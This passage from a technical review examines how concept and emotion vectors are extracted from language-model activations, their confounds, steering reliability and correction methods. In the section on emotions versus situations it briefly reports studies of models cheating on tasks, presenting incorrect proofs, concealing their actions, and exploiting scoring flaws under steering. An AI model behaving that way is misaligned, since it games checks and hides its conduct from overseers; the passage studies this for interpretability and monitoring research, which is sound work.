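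When a high-scoring document contained the emotion word itself, the peak was on that word in 9 of 148 documents (6.1%). For comparison, the high-scoring documents average about 1,150 tokens, so a randomly chosen token would land on a word that occurs once about 0.1% of the time. The stories left out the emotion words, so there is no particular reason to expect the vectors to peak on them. A pooled difference is built from averages over whole texts, so individual tokens need not have sensible scores.

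### How much the pipeline matters

The choice of stories affects some results more than the choice of model does. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories per emotion for all 171 emotions, then ran both models on both sets of stories. In all four combinations, the first component's correlation with human valence ratings reached at least 0.72 in some layer. But the second component's correlation with arousal peaked at 0.21 or below on the Apertus stories and at 0.41 to 0.45 on the Gemma stories, whichever model processed them.

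Both models show the same pattern, so the stories must be responsible. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. But with only nine stories per emotion, one set could by chance contain clearer examples of arousal, and both models would show the effect because both were given the same stories.

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, found high agreement between models when the pipeline stayed fixed. Jeong ran 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the same passages about 21 emotions, took the last token's hidden state and subtracted the average over emotions. Among the chat versions of five model families, the cosines between emotion vectors had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. This agreement does not rule out confounds, because all the models read the same passages. If the angry passages were shorter or contained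 more dialogue, every model's "angry" vector could reflect that.

Jeong then changed the pipeline. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the emotion vectors came from stories that the models wrote themselves, in two versions that differed in eight ways:

- the number of prompts
- the number of stories per prompt
- whether the model always chose the likeliest next token or picked at random
- the maximum story length
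- whether the hidden state came from the middle or the end of the story
- the layer
- whether the prompt used the chat format
- whether the subtracted average came from neutral stories or from all emotions

The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.02 in Mistral and 0.03 in Llama. Jeong concludes that these seemingly minor choices can matter more than the choice between reading prewritten passages and generating stories. Hollowell cites this result as a reason for matching Anthropic's method so closely.

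But sampling noise could explain much of the disagreement. One version used a single prompt and a single story per emotion. The other used five prompts and ten stories per prompt, but the model always chose the most likely next token, so repeating a prompt should produce the same story. The 50 stories may amount to only about five distinct ones. Vectors from so few texts, with one hidden state per text, could disagree even if the pipelines were identical. Split-half agreement within each version would show how much of the disagreement is noise. Jeong also changed all eight choices at once, so the result does not show which of them matter. The paper's descriptions of one version also conflict on whether its numerical precision differed.

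The same problem affects Jeong's test of precision. Running a model with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers gave rank correlations of only 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama, but the model wrote new stories at each precision. Hollowell compared 16-bit and 32-bit numbers on the same stories and found cosines of at least 0.9998 between the resulting vectors. This suggests that much of the change in Jeong's test may come from the stories, though precision could have a larger effect at 8 bits. Jeong's earlier study, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), found that generated stories separate emotions better than prewritten passages, but the later paper notes that precision also varied in that comparison for the two largest models.

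### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may represent situations that tend to go with emotions. Stories about desperate people are mostly about people running out of options. A direction for "few options left" would therefore separate these stories from others, score high for the user with the eviction notice, and might change the model's behaviour when added to its activations. On this view, "desperate" is a natural label for people but doesn't match the model's own categories.

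Peiris applies this idea to results in Anthropic's system card (a report on abilities and safety) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. When the model fails repeatedly at a task, the "desperate" score rises, and it falls once the model finds a way forward, even by cheating. While the model was presenting an incorrect proof, its "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores rose. In other experiments, vectors for negative emotions made destructive actions less likely, but so did a vector for perfectionism, a personality trait. Peiris thinks the model tracks whether it is stuck, has a way forward or needs to be careful, and that this explains all these cases.

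Not all of this evidence favours situations over emotions. People are also satisfied with incorrect proofs when they think the proofs are right. The vectors for paranoia and perfectionism could both include a component for caution even if emotion vectors in general do not. Stronger evidence comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that steering with "desperate" made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to exploit flaws in how a task was scored, but its writing showed no signs of desperation. If the vector represented the emotion in the ordinary sense, one might expect it to affect the tone as well.

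The shared topics rule out the simplest version of Peiris's argument, because the same eviction notice appears in stories about every emotion. They do not control for the circumstances that Claude added to make each emotion believable. A researcher could separate emotion from circumstances by keeping the situation fixed and changing only the character's reaction. For example, two people could receive the same bad news and have the same means to deal with it, but one panics and the other laughs. The Tylenol test did roughly the reverse. It varied the danger while the user felt great, and the "terrified" score changed with the danger, so "danger" would be as good a label as "terrified" for what the vector detected in that test.

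Peiris proposes a different test, which is to measure the emotion vectors' activation during the episodes in the system card where the model concealed what it was doing. Anthropic analysed these episodes with other tools and did not report emotion scores. If the emotion vectors' activation does not change while features for concealment are active, monitoring emotions would miss behaviour that matters for safety.

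### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Vectors for personality traits raise a further problem, because they usually come from answers that the model writes under different instructions. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation), one encouraging a trait such as sycophancy or evil and the other discouraging it. The models answered the same questions under both prompts. Chen and colleagues discarded answers that did not fit the instruction, averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each remaining answer, and computed the difference in means between the two sets. Averaging over the answer gave vectors that steered better than those from the prompt's last token or from the average over the prompt's tokens.

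Using the same questions for both sets of answers controls for topic, and averaging only over the answer excludes the conversation's first token, which has a massive activation. But the answers can still differ in length and style, because the basic recipe doesn't match them on either. An evil answer might be a long tirade and its counterpart a short, polite explanation. Every token of the answer can also attend to the system prompt, so the average may encode the instruction to be evil as well as the evil content of the answer.

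One result in "Persona Vectors" suggests that a persona vector partly reflects the instruction to show or avoid the trait. The paper projected the last hidden state before the answer onto the persona vector and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the answer showed the trait. Most of this came from differences between prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it, and the correlations were more modest among prompts of the same type. A researcher could isolate the effect of the answers by feeding them back to the model without the system prompts and recomputing the vector. Asking for both kinds of answer in the same format, with the same number of sentences, would show how much of the remaining difference is due to length and layout.

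In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) also averaged activations over answers. They had three open models play 275 roles, and subtracted each model's average over roles from the average for its default answers. Steering away from the assistant end of this axis made the models more likely to identify as someone else. At high strength, it often made their writing mystical and theatrical. This could be a side effect of taking on a different persona, or it could come from a style component in the difference, since answers written as a ghost or an oracle are more theatrical than an assistant's usual answers. Comparing the role-play answers with default answers rewritten in a theatrical style would help distinguish these explanations.

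Lu and colleagues report that the axis also exists in models without assistant training, where it promotes helpful human roles such as consultants and coaches. Emotion vectors also seem to depend little on assistant training. Hollowell found them in a base model, and in Jeong's five main model families, the cosines between emotion vectors had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the base and chat versions. But a vector that originates in pretraining could still encode style or answer length, because models learn about those from ordinary text too.

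### Differences between two versions of a model

Instead of comparing two sets of texts, a researcher can run two versions of a model on the same texts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this to study fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. They took 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data and computed

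$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_x\left[h_j^{\text{ft}}(x)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\right],$$

where $h_j^{\text{ft}}(x)$ and $h_j^{\text{base}}(x)$ are the hidden states at position $j$ of text $x$ after and before fine-tuning, and $N$ is the number of texts. They used the middle layer and the first five positions. They averaged over texts but kept each position separate, so this is a difference in means without pooling over tokens.

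The original and fine-tuned models process the same tokens at the same positions, so any difference between their activations must come from the change in weights, not from text length, topic, punctuation or vocabulary. The comparison requires both models to use roughly the same coordinates, which is plausible because the fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the original and fine-tuning usually changes it only slightly.

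Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models built from seven original models. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about how to bake cakes. Others had learned to give bad medical advice or to play a game with a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. To interpret a difference, they inserted it into a prompt that normally makes the model repeat a token, and recorded which tokens the model predicted. For the cat model, the top predictions included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the type of fine-tuning. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's hidden states also made the model write text similar to its training data.

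They then asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had learned. With these results and five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models, it identified at least the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. This is a stricter test of meaning than is usual for concept vectors, because GPT-5 had to find the label itself, whereas researchers usually choose a label first and collect texts to match it.

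Even with identical inputs, the activation difference can reflect confounds in the fine-tuning data. If all the training documents are about cakes and also resemble scientific articles, it can contain both the subject and the style. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments", which show the subject but not that the advice was bad. GPT-5, using only the activation results, detected misaligned training data or unusual behaviour in three of the six models trained on harmful advice.

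Chen and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction to measure whether fine-tuning changes a model's personality. They computed the shift in activations between the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, then measured the size of that shift along each persona vector. The shift along a vector correlated with how strongly the fine-tuned model showed the matching trait, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97. But correlations with other traits ranged from 0.34 to 0.86, so part of the shift was probably common to several kinds of bad behaviour.

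### Overfitting as an explanation

A model trained on documents about cakes represents baking even at the start of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues suspect that this is a form of overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so the model can reduce its training error by representing that subject whatever the input.

To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's hidden states along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's component:

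$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}}=P\,h^{\text{base}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta_j\bar\delta_j^\top}{\|\bar\delta_j\|^2}.$$

If the component is a constant bias towards the training subject, removing it should worsen predictions on the fine-tuning data and improve them on unrelated text. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on unrelated text improved in the Qwen and Llama models but got slightly worse in the Gemma model. Minder and colleagues attribute the Gemma result to larger changes during fine-tuning, which make any replacement from the original model disruptive.

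Their baseline used differences between hidden states at random positions in chat data. They chose these because a completely random vector might lie in directions that the model ignores, so replacing the component along it would have little effect. Replacing components along the baseline differences had effects close to zero except in the Gemma model, where they were larger. Even there, the effect of the fine-tuning difference on the fine-tuning data was much larger than the baseline effect.

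Minder and colleagues varied the training data by mixing ordinary web text into 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of both, GPT-5's average score no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the level for identifying the broad subject. However, the mixture also made the Llama model less likely to learn the false facts, which may partly explain its weaker traces.

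Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no readable traces, so the method works best when the training data have one obvious subject. Even then, a difference can show what the training documents had in common without showing how that will affect the model's behavior.

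## Steering experiments and what they prove about a direction

If a pooled difference is the direction of a concept, adding it to a model's hidden states should change how strongly the output expresses that concept. Adding a difference in means usually shifts behaviour the intended way when averaged over examples, but it often fails on individual ones. Even reliable steering does not show that a vector represents the concept it is named after.

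### Average effects and single examples

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran an early large test of reliability. They applied Contrastive Activation Addition to 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's stated personality or views, in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they measured

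$$m=\text{logit}(y_+)-\text{logit}(y_-),$$

where a logit is the model's raw score for an answer, $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_-$ is the other one. They added each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its raw length, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope steerability, and it is positive if the vector works as intended.

The slope varied widely between questions in the same dataset. In several datasets it was negative for almost half of the questions, and on those questions steering more strongly towards the behaviour made the model less likely to choose it.

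Some of this variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was A, and others when it was B. This happened even though each letter was the desired answer equally often in the training questions, which should cancel the letter component of the vector. Suppose the behaviour contributes an effect of 1 to every question, while the letter adds 2 if the desired answer is A and subtracts 2 if it is B. The effects are then 3 and −1, so the average is positive although steering shifts the answers to half of the questions the wrong way. Some datasets did show two such clusters of effects, one of them negative. In others, answer letters and the choice between "yes" and "no" explained little of the variation.

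The vectors carried over fairly well to new prompts. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, steerability across datasets still correlated with its original values, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer less well between prompts when the unsteered model behaved differently under each. This is a practical problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it does not already do.

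Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 such datasets in the same Llama model. Steering moved about a third of the examples the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would move about half of them the wrong way, so the worst datasets were at chance. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the average effect is 0.43 times the standard deviation when a third of the examples move the wrong way, and 1.9 times when 3% do.

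### Predicting whether a vector will work

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training data that predict success. One is how well the differences for single pairs agree with the vector, measured by their average cosine similarity to it. The other is how well the vector separates the two classes:

$$d'=\frac{m_+-m_-}{\sqrt{(s_+^2+s_-^2)/2}},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average scores of the positive and negative hidden states along the vector, and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are the variances of those scores. Datasets with higher values had larger average effects and fewer examples that moved the wrong way.

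In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when one fixed direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause, because vectors built from different samples of 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99. But low agreement between individual examples' activation differences could also mean that a dataset mixes several behaviours under one label, as Tan and colleagues suggest.

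Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to 38 datasets and six newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Their best predictor of steerability was the signal-to-noise ratio

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\|v\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_+)+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_-)},$$

where $v$ is the difference in means and $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. Its correlation with steerability was 0.69 to 0.82 in single models. Over all models, it was 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. Agreement between pairs predicted steerability almost as well.

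Some of this correlation may come from vector length alone. If Bhattarai and Alhanai added each vector at its raw length, as Tan and colleagues did, a longer vector would produce both a steeper slope and a higher ratio. Scaling all vectors to the same length would remove this link. The objection applies less to the share of examples that move the wrong way, because for small pushes a vector's length does not affect the sign of its effect.

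To find out why the ratio predicts success, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial hidden states from a known concept direction and a random mixture of other features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the difference in means and the true direction. The earlier formula for sampling noise leads one to expect this. If the true ratio is $s$ and each class has $N$ texts, the cosine is roughly

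$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{s+1/N}}.$$

But in the artificial data, only the concept differed systematically between the classes. In real data, a confound would increase the ratio too, just as it makes the differences for single pairs more parallel. A high ratio therefore suggests that the vector has captured some consistent difference, but not necessarily the intended one.

### Detection and steering in AXBENCH

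All three groups measured the scores of multiple-choice answers. For AXBENCH, Wu and colleagues instead had two Gemma 2 models write answers of up to 128 tokens while being steered towards 500 concepts. For each concept, they used half of the instructions to choose the best of 14 steering strengths, then scored the answers to the other half from 0 to 2. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

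| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Classifier on word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | – | 0.741 |

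The difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but asking for the concept in a prompt steered the model almost four times as well. The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference in means but steered less than half as well. For a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions from unlabelled text, choosing features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but not steering. In PoolBench, Agarwal also found only weak steering effects.

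The vectors may have had a substantial effect despite the low steering scores. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so an answer that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction gets zero. Stronger steering always made answers less relevant, and at the earlier layers it eventually weakened the concept too.

The positive and negative training texts also differed in more than the concept. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts, while the Gemma model wrote the negative ones. The positive texts for a concept all answered instructions from one genre, such as code, while the negative texts mixed prose, code and mathematics. The difference in means could therefore reflect differences in writing style and genre as well as the concept. Some of the negative texts in the detection test also came from GPT-4o mini, which makes that test harder to pass on style alone, but any style component would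 still be in the vector during steering.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

In the earlier example with unequal noise, the best detector mostly ignored a noisy coordinate that differed between angry and calm texts. A detector can also use a coordinate that does not differ between them at all. Suppose coordinate 1 rises with both anger and exclamation marks, while coordinate 2 rises only with exclamation marks. The angry and calm texts contain equally many exclamation marks on average, so the difference in means is (1, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have a variance of 1, and they have a correlation of 0.9. The best linear detector is then

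$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting most of coordinate 2 removes the noise that exclamation marks add to coordinate 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95.

The detector is a worse choice for steering than the difference in means. Adding it at length 1 raises coordinate 1 by only 0.74 and lowers coordinate 2 by 0.67, although anger does not affect coordinate 2. If the tone of the model's output depends on the sum of the two coordinates, the detector has only 7% of the effect of the difference in means.

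In the example, $d'$ is only 1 along the difference in means but 2.3 along the best detector. A low $d'$ along the difference in means therefore does not show that the hidden states lack the concept.

### Detection and steering in three recent models

Sadeghi and Becker compared detection and steering in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using directions ranging from the covariance-corrected detector to the plain difference in means. For truthfulness, the direction near the best detector changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did, at equal disturbance of neutral text. In the main experiment on sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means. But when the detection texts matched the steering prompts, a sentiment direction with the same strength of correction as the truthfulness detector was only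 22% to 54% as effective as the difference in means.

Geometry explains most of the gap. The strongly corrected directions had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference in means, so most of each push was perpendicular to it. These directions disturbed neutral text less, so Sadeghi and Becker could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them, but this did not make up for the low alignment. In a sweep over ten layers per model, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

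The sweep also shows that a concept can remain easy to detect after it has become hard to change. In Llama, the best AUROC for truthfulness fell only from 0.960 at layer 14 to 0.937 at layer 28, while the effect of adding the difference in means fell from 0.333 to 0.011 on the log-likelihood scale. Late layers are not always hard to steer, since the effect for sentiment rose from 0.849 to 1.135 between the same two layers.

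Sadeghi and Becker then tested whether directions from one model work in another. They used neutral text to fit linear maps between the hidden states of each pair of models. Detectors kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, while differences in means kept 44% to 93% of the target's steering effect. The detector kept the larger share in 11 of 12 comparisons. This is suggestive, but the comparisons involve only three models, and the maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text. The two percentages also measure different things, so the gap between them is only approximate.

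Sadeghi and Becker also compared last-token pooling with mean pooling for detection, choosing the best direction on the path for each rule. Mean pooling lowered the AUROC for truthfulness by 0.007 to 0.016, a statistically significant drop in two of the three models. It raised the AUROC for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of these gains remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results fit the idea that averaging works best for properties present throughout a text. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with mean-pooled vectors, so the results do not show which pooling rule produces better steering vectors.

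Scoring every token and keeping the maximum was worse in all six cases, by 0.043 to 0.101. But the direction came from last tokens only, so this does not show that maximum pooling would fail with a direction built from all tokens.

### The non-identifiability argument

Even a vector that steers reliably may not be the only one that does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many vectors have the same effect, so behaviour cannot reveal which one the model uses for a concept. Let $J$ be the matrix of how much each output logit changes when each coordinate of the hidden state changes slightly. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of a vector $v$ then changes the logits by about $\alpha Jv$. If there is another vector $v_0$ with $Jv_0=0$, then

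$$J(v+v_0)=Jv.$$

To this approximation, $v$ and $v+v_0$ have identical effects on every logit. For example, if the output depends only on the first two of three coordinates, the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) steer the output identically, although their cosine similarity is only 0.04.

Adding the same number to every coordinate of a steering vector does not change the output of a model like GPT-2, because LayerNorm removes any such constant.

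It is less clear whether many such directions exist in other models. $J$ has a row for each vocabulary item and a column for each coordinate of the hidden state. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, so the dimensions of $J$ don't guarantee that any direction is invisible. $J$ also differs between prompts, so $v_0$ would have to be invisible for every prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of invisible directions indirectly, from how hidden states varied across 200 prompts. The states varied noticeably along only 57 to 63 directions in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5 3B. But with one hidden state per prompt, 200 prompts give hidden states that can vary along at most 199 directions in any model. Also, a direction along which hidden states rarely vary could still change the output if a researcher pushed along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they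 did not verify that the directions with little variation are the invisible ones.

### Their experiments

Venkatesh and Kurapath computed difference-in-means vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment, using 50 pairs of prompts per trait. They added a random perpendicular vector to each one and used classifiers to compare the outputs steered by the original and altered vectors. Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible.

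This result does not show that other directions can have the same effect as $v$, because $v+v_\perp$ still contains all of $v$. Even if $v$ were the only direction that affected formality, adding a perpendicular vector would not change the formality score. Steering with $v_\perp$ alone would be a better test.

They also compared the difference in means with the first principal component of the same hidden states. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects differed by a Cohen's $d$ of at most 0.26 in absolute value. The cosine was −0.54 for sentiment in Llama. For two vectors of equal length with that cosine to have the same effect, the part of the second perpendicular to the first would need to change sentiment about 1.5 times as much as the whole first vector. A simpler explanation is that neither vector had much effect at the steering strength used.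 The classifier comparison of these two vectors does not include unsteered outputs, so it cannot rule this out.

A further test used prompts on the original topics and on new topics and genres. On the original topics, $d$ was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these values to noisy classifiers, but noisier scores have a larger standard deviation, which would make $d$ smaller for the same difference in averages.

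### Equal scores do not imply equal content

Their comparison of raw logits is more informative, but it counts against their explanation. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length changed the next-token logits 54% to 105% as much as the original steering did. If the model were insensitive to the perpendicular vectors, the change would have been close to zero. The classifiers gave similar scores to outputs that came from quite different logits.

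Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that these changes were 27% to 53% smaller than the changes from replacing $v$ with a random vector. The difference can be explained without invisible directions, because replacing $v$ both removes its effect and adds the effect of another vector. If $v$ changes the logits by $a$ and an unrelated vector changes them by $b$, the expected distance between the two results is about $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. For formality in Llama, $a$ is 119 and $b$ is 64, which gives 135, and the measured distance was 137. The formula is within 15% of the measured distance for all ten combinations of trait and model.

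Successfully steering a model with a vector does not identify how the model represents a concept, because different vectors can have the same measured effect. Suppose formality depends only on coordinate 1, answer length depends only on coordinate 2, and coordinate 3 affects nothing. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) all raise formality equally. The first and third have identical effects, but the second also changes the length of the answers. Someone who measured only formality could not tell the three apart. If five scores depend linearly on a vector with 4,096 coordinates, the vectors that give the same five scores still form a space of at least 4,091 dimensions.

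Other experiments provide better evidence that different vectors can steer similarly. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same examples with seven types of prompts, which varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction or worked examples. The cosines between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no type clearly steered better than the others. Sadeghi and Becker transferred a vector for "unknown" from Qwen to Gemma, where it had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's own vector. On questions where the model was wrong and unsure, the transferred vector still raised Gemma's rate of "don't know" answers by 7 percentage points, compared with 18 points for Gemma's own vector and 1 point for a random one.

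Venkatesh and Kurapath compare vectors only by their effects on outputs, but researchers can also use hidden states to rule out many vectors that steer equally well, so the difference in means is not arbitrary. For example, suppose that adding coordinate 3 to a steering vector does not change the output. If angry and calm texts do not differ along that coordinate, their difference in means will not include it. Researchers still need to control for length, topic and format, because examining hidden states does not rule out a confound that differs between the two sets of texts.

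### What a convincing causal test needs

Steering experiments should compare the steered model with the same model steered by random vectors of equal length. For their "unknown" vector, Sadeghi and Becker computed the difference in activations between questions that a model could not answer correctly in six attempts and questions that it could. Adding this vector made Llama, Qwen and Gemma admit ignorance more often on uncertain errors, by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random vectors that disturbed neutral text equally produced increases of only 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect depended on the direction. The "unknown" vector also corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the errors on questions that the models sometimes answered correctly, but random vectors corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so these corrections were probably not specific to the vector.

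Random vectors can be a weak control, because many of them point in directions along which hidden states hardly vary. Steering experiments should therefore also test differences in means for unrelated concepts, and vectors computed after randomly swapping the labels within pairs. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, so repeating the comparison with vectors scaled to disturb the model equally is also useful.

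A dose-response curve, which shows how the effect changes with steering strength, including negative strengths, is more informative than its slope alone. Suppose one vector gives anger scores of 1, 2 and 3 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, and another gives 2, 2 and 4. A straight line fitted to either curve has a slope of 1, but only the first vector reduces anger when subtracted. If both positive and negative strengths increased the score, the vector might just be disrupting the model.

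At each strength, the researcher should also measure effects on related concepts and side effects such as changes in fluency, relevance, answer length and performance on unrelated tasks. An anger vector that increases sadness and fear as much as anger may represent negative emotion in general. Similarly, the emotion vectors could all affect preferences through valence.

The effect should also hold in formats the researcher did not use to build the vector. When Gao and colleagues reassigned the answer letters, for example, many vectors still steered the model toward the original letter rather than the answer it had stood for. A vector built from multiple-choice questions should work with new answer letters and in free text, and a vector built from stories should work in correspondence and conversations.

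Finally, the researcher should both add the direction and remove it. Adding it shows that the model can respond to it, while removing it tests whether the model relies on it. One way to remove it is to replace each hidden state's component along the unit vector $\hat v$ with its average:

$$h\leftarrow h-\big[\hat v\cdot(h-\mu)\big]\hat v,$$

where $\mu$ is the average hidden state on a reference set. This removes the variation along $\hat v$ without also removing a constant that the model may need. Subtracting a fixed steering vector is not the same, because it shifts every hidden state equally and leaves the differences between them intact. To see whether the effect is specific, the researcher can remove an unrelated direction with similar variance and compare the results.

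If adding an anger vector makes the output angrier but removing it does not affect how the model handles angry text, the model may normally use another direction or have a second copy of the information elsewhere. If removing it impairs the model's handling of angry text but adding it has little effect, the direction may be only one part of how the model represents anger.

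## Tests of corrections: centering, projection and matching

A researcher who suspects a confound in a difference vector can edit the vectors or collect texts that do not differ in the confound. Editing takes little effort and works on existing data. But an edit removes everything that meets its criterion, such as lying along the direction of greatest variance, and this sometimes includes the concept itself.

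### Centering

Centering subtracts the average $m$ of a reference corpus from every vector. It leaves the differences between vectors unchanged, because $m$ cancels. It does change the cosines between texts, sometimes for the worse. In Liu and Shu's story experiment, centering and rescaling reversed a real effect.

Centering matters for steering when a researcher has only one set of texts and uses its average activation as the steering vector. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each hidden state as $\alpha_i f+b+v_i$, where $f$ is the wanted direction, $b$ the shared offset and $v_i$ noise. Averaging removes the noise but leaves $b$, which can be much longer than the part along $f$. They therefore subtract the average activation over a sample of general training text, which makes the vector a difference in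 means with general text as the comparison set.

They tested this on GPT-J-6B with six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They averaged hidden states from prompts that contained worked examples, then added the average to prompts without examples. At layer 15, accuracy was 29.2% with the raw average and 45.7% with the centered one. Most of the gain came from capitals and English-to-French translation. Centering did not help at every layer, and differences in anisotropy between layers did not seem to predict which layers it would help.

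Jorgensen and colleagues also steered GPT-2 Small away from toxic text using its average activation on "loving" texts written by GPT-3.5. The centered vector reduced toxicity more than the raw average did. But the loving texts differ from general text in authorship as well as in lovingness, so the centered vector probably still contains some of GPT-3.5's style.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, shows how centering can appear to improve cosines without doing so. Robbani gave Mistral-7B descriptions of 169 demographic groups, each defined by two attributes, such as age and party or race and religion. The test was whether groups with similar last-token hidden states also give similar answers in real surveys. At layer 17, centering raised the rank correlation over all the groups together from 0.185 to 0.301. Within each of the three attribute combinations that Robbani checked, it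 lowered the correlation:

| Groups compared | Before centering | After centering |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations together | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

Robbani concludes that centering put the different combinations on a more similar scale but did not sharpen the comparison of groups within any of them. Centering would have changed nothing if the comparison had used Euclidean distances instead of cosines.

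### Removing top components

In 2018, Mu and Viswanath proposed a stronger correction for word vectors, which is to center them and then remove their top $k$ principal components $u_1,\dots,u_k$:

$$x\;\leftarrow\;(x-m)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[u_i\cdot(x-m)\big]u_i.$$

Unlike centering, projecting out the highest-variance directions changes the differences between pooled activations. It can remove confounds that cause a lot of variance, such as language or a massive activation, but it removes the concept if the concept causes more variance than the confounds do.

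Suppose angry texts average (3, 0) and calm texts (−3, 0), and coordinate 2 represents topic. Within each group, the variance is 1 along coordinate 1 and 4 along coordinate 2. If a share $s$ of the texts is angry, the total variance along coordinate 1 is $1+36s(1-s)$. With equal numbers of angry and calm texts this is 10, so coordinate 1 is the top principal component, and removing it moves both averages to (0, 0). If only 5% are angry, the variance along coordinate 1 is 2.7, which is less than the 4 along coordinate 2. The top component is then topic, and removing it leaves the anger difference of (6, 0) intact. Computing the components from a separate neutral corpus is therefore safer, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for their emotion vectors.

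Whitening equalises the variance in every direction, so it shrinks high-variance directions without deleting them and magnifies the others. Suppose coordinate 1 is the concept and coordinate 2 is a confound, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.1 in neutral text. Whitening turns a difference of (3, 0.2) into (1, 2), and its cosine with the concept axis falls from 0.998 to 0.45.

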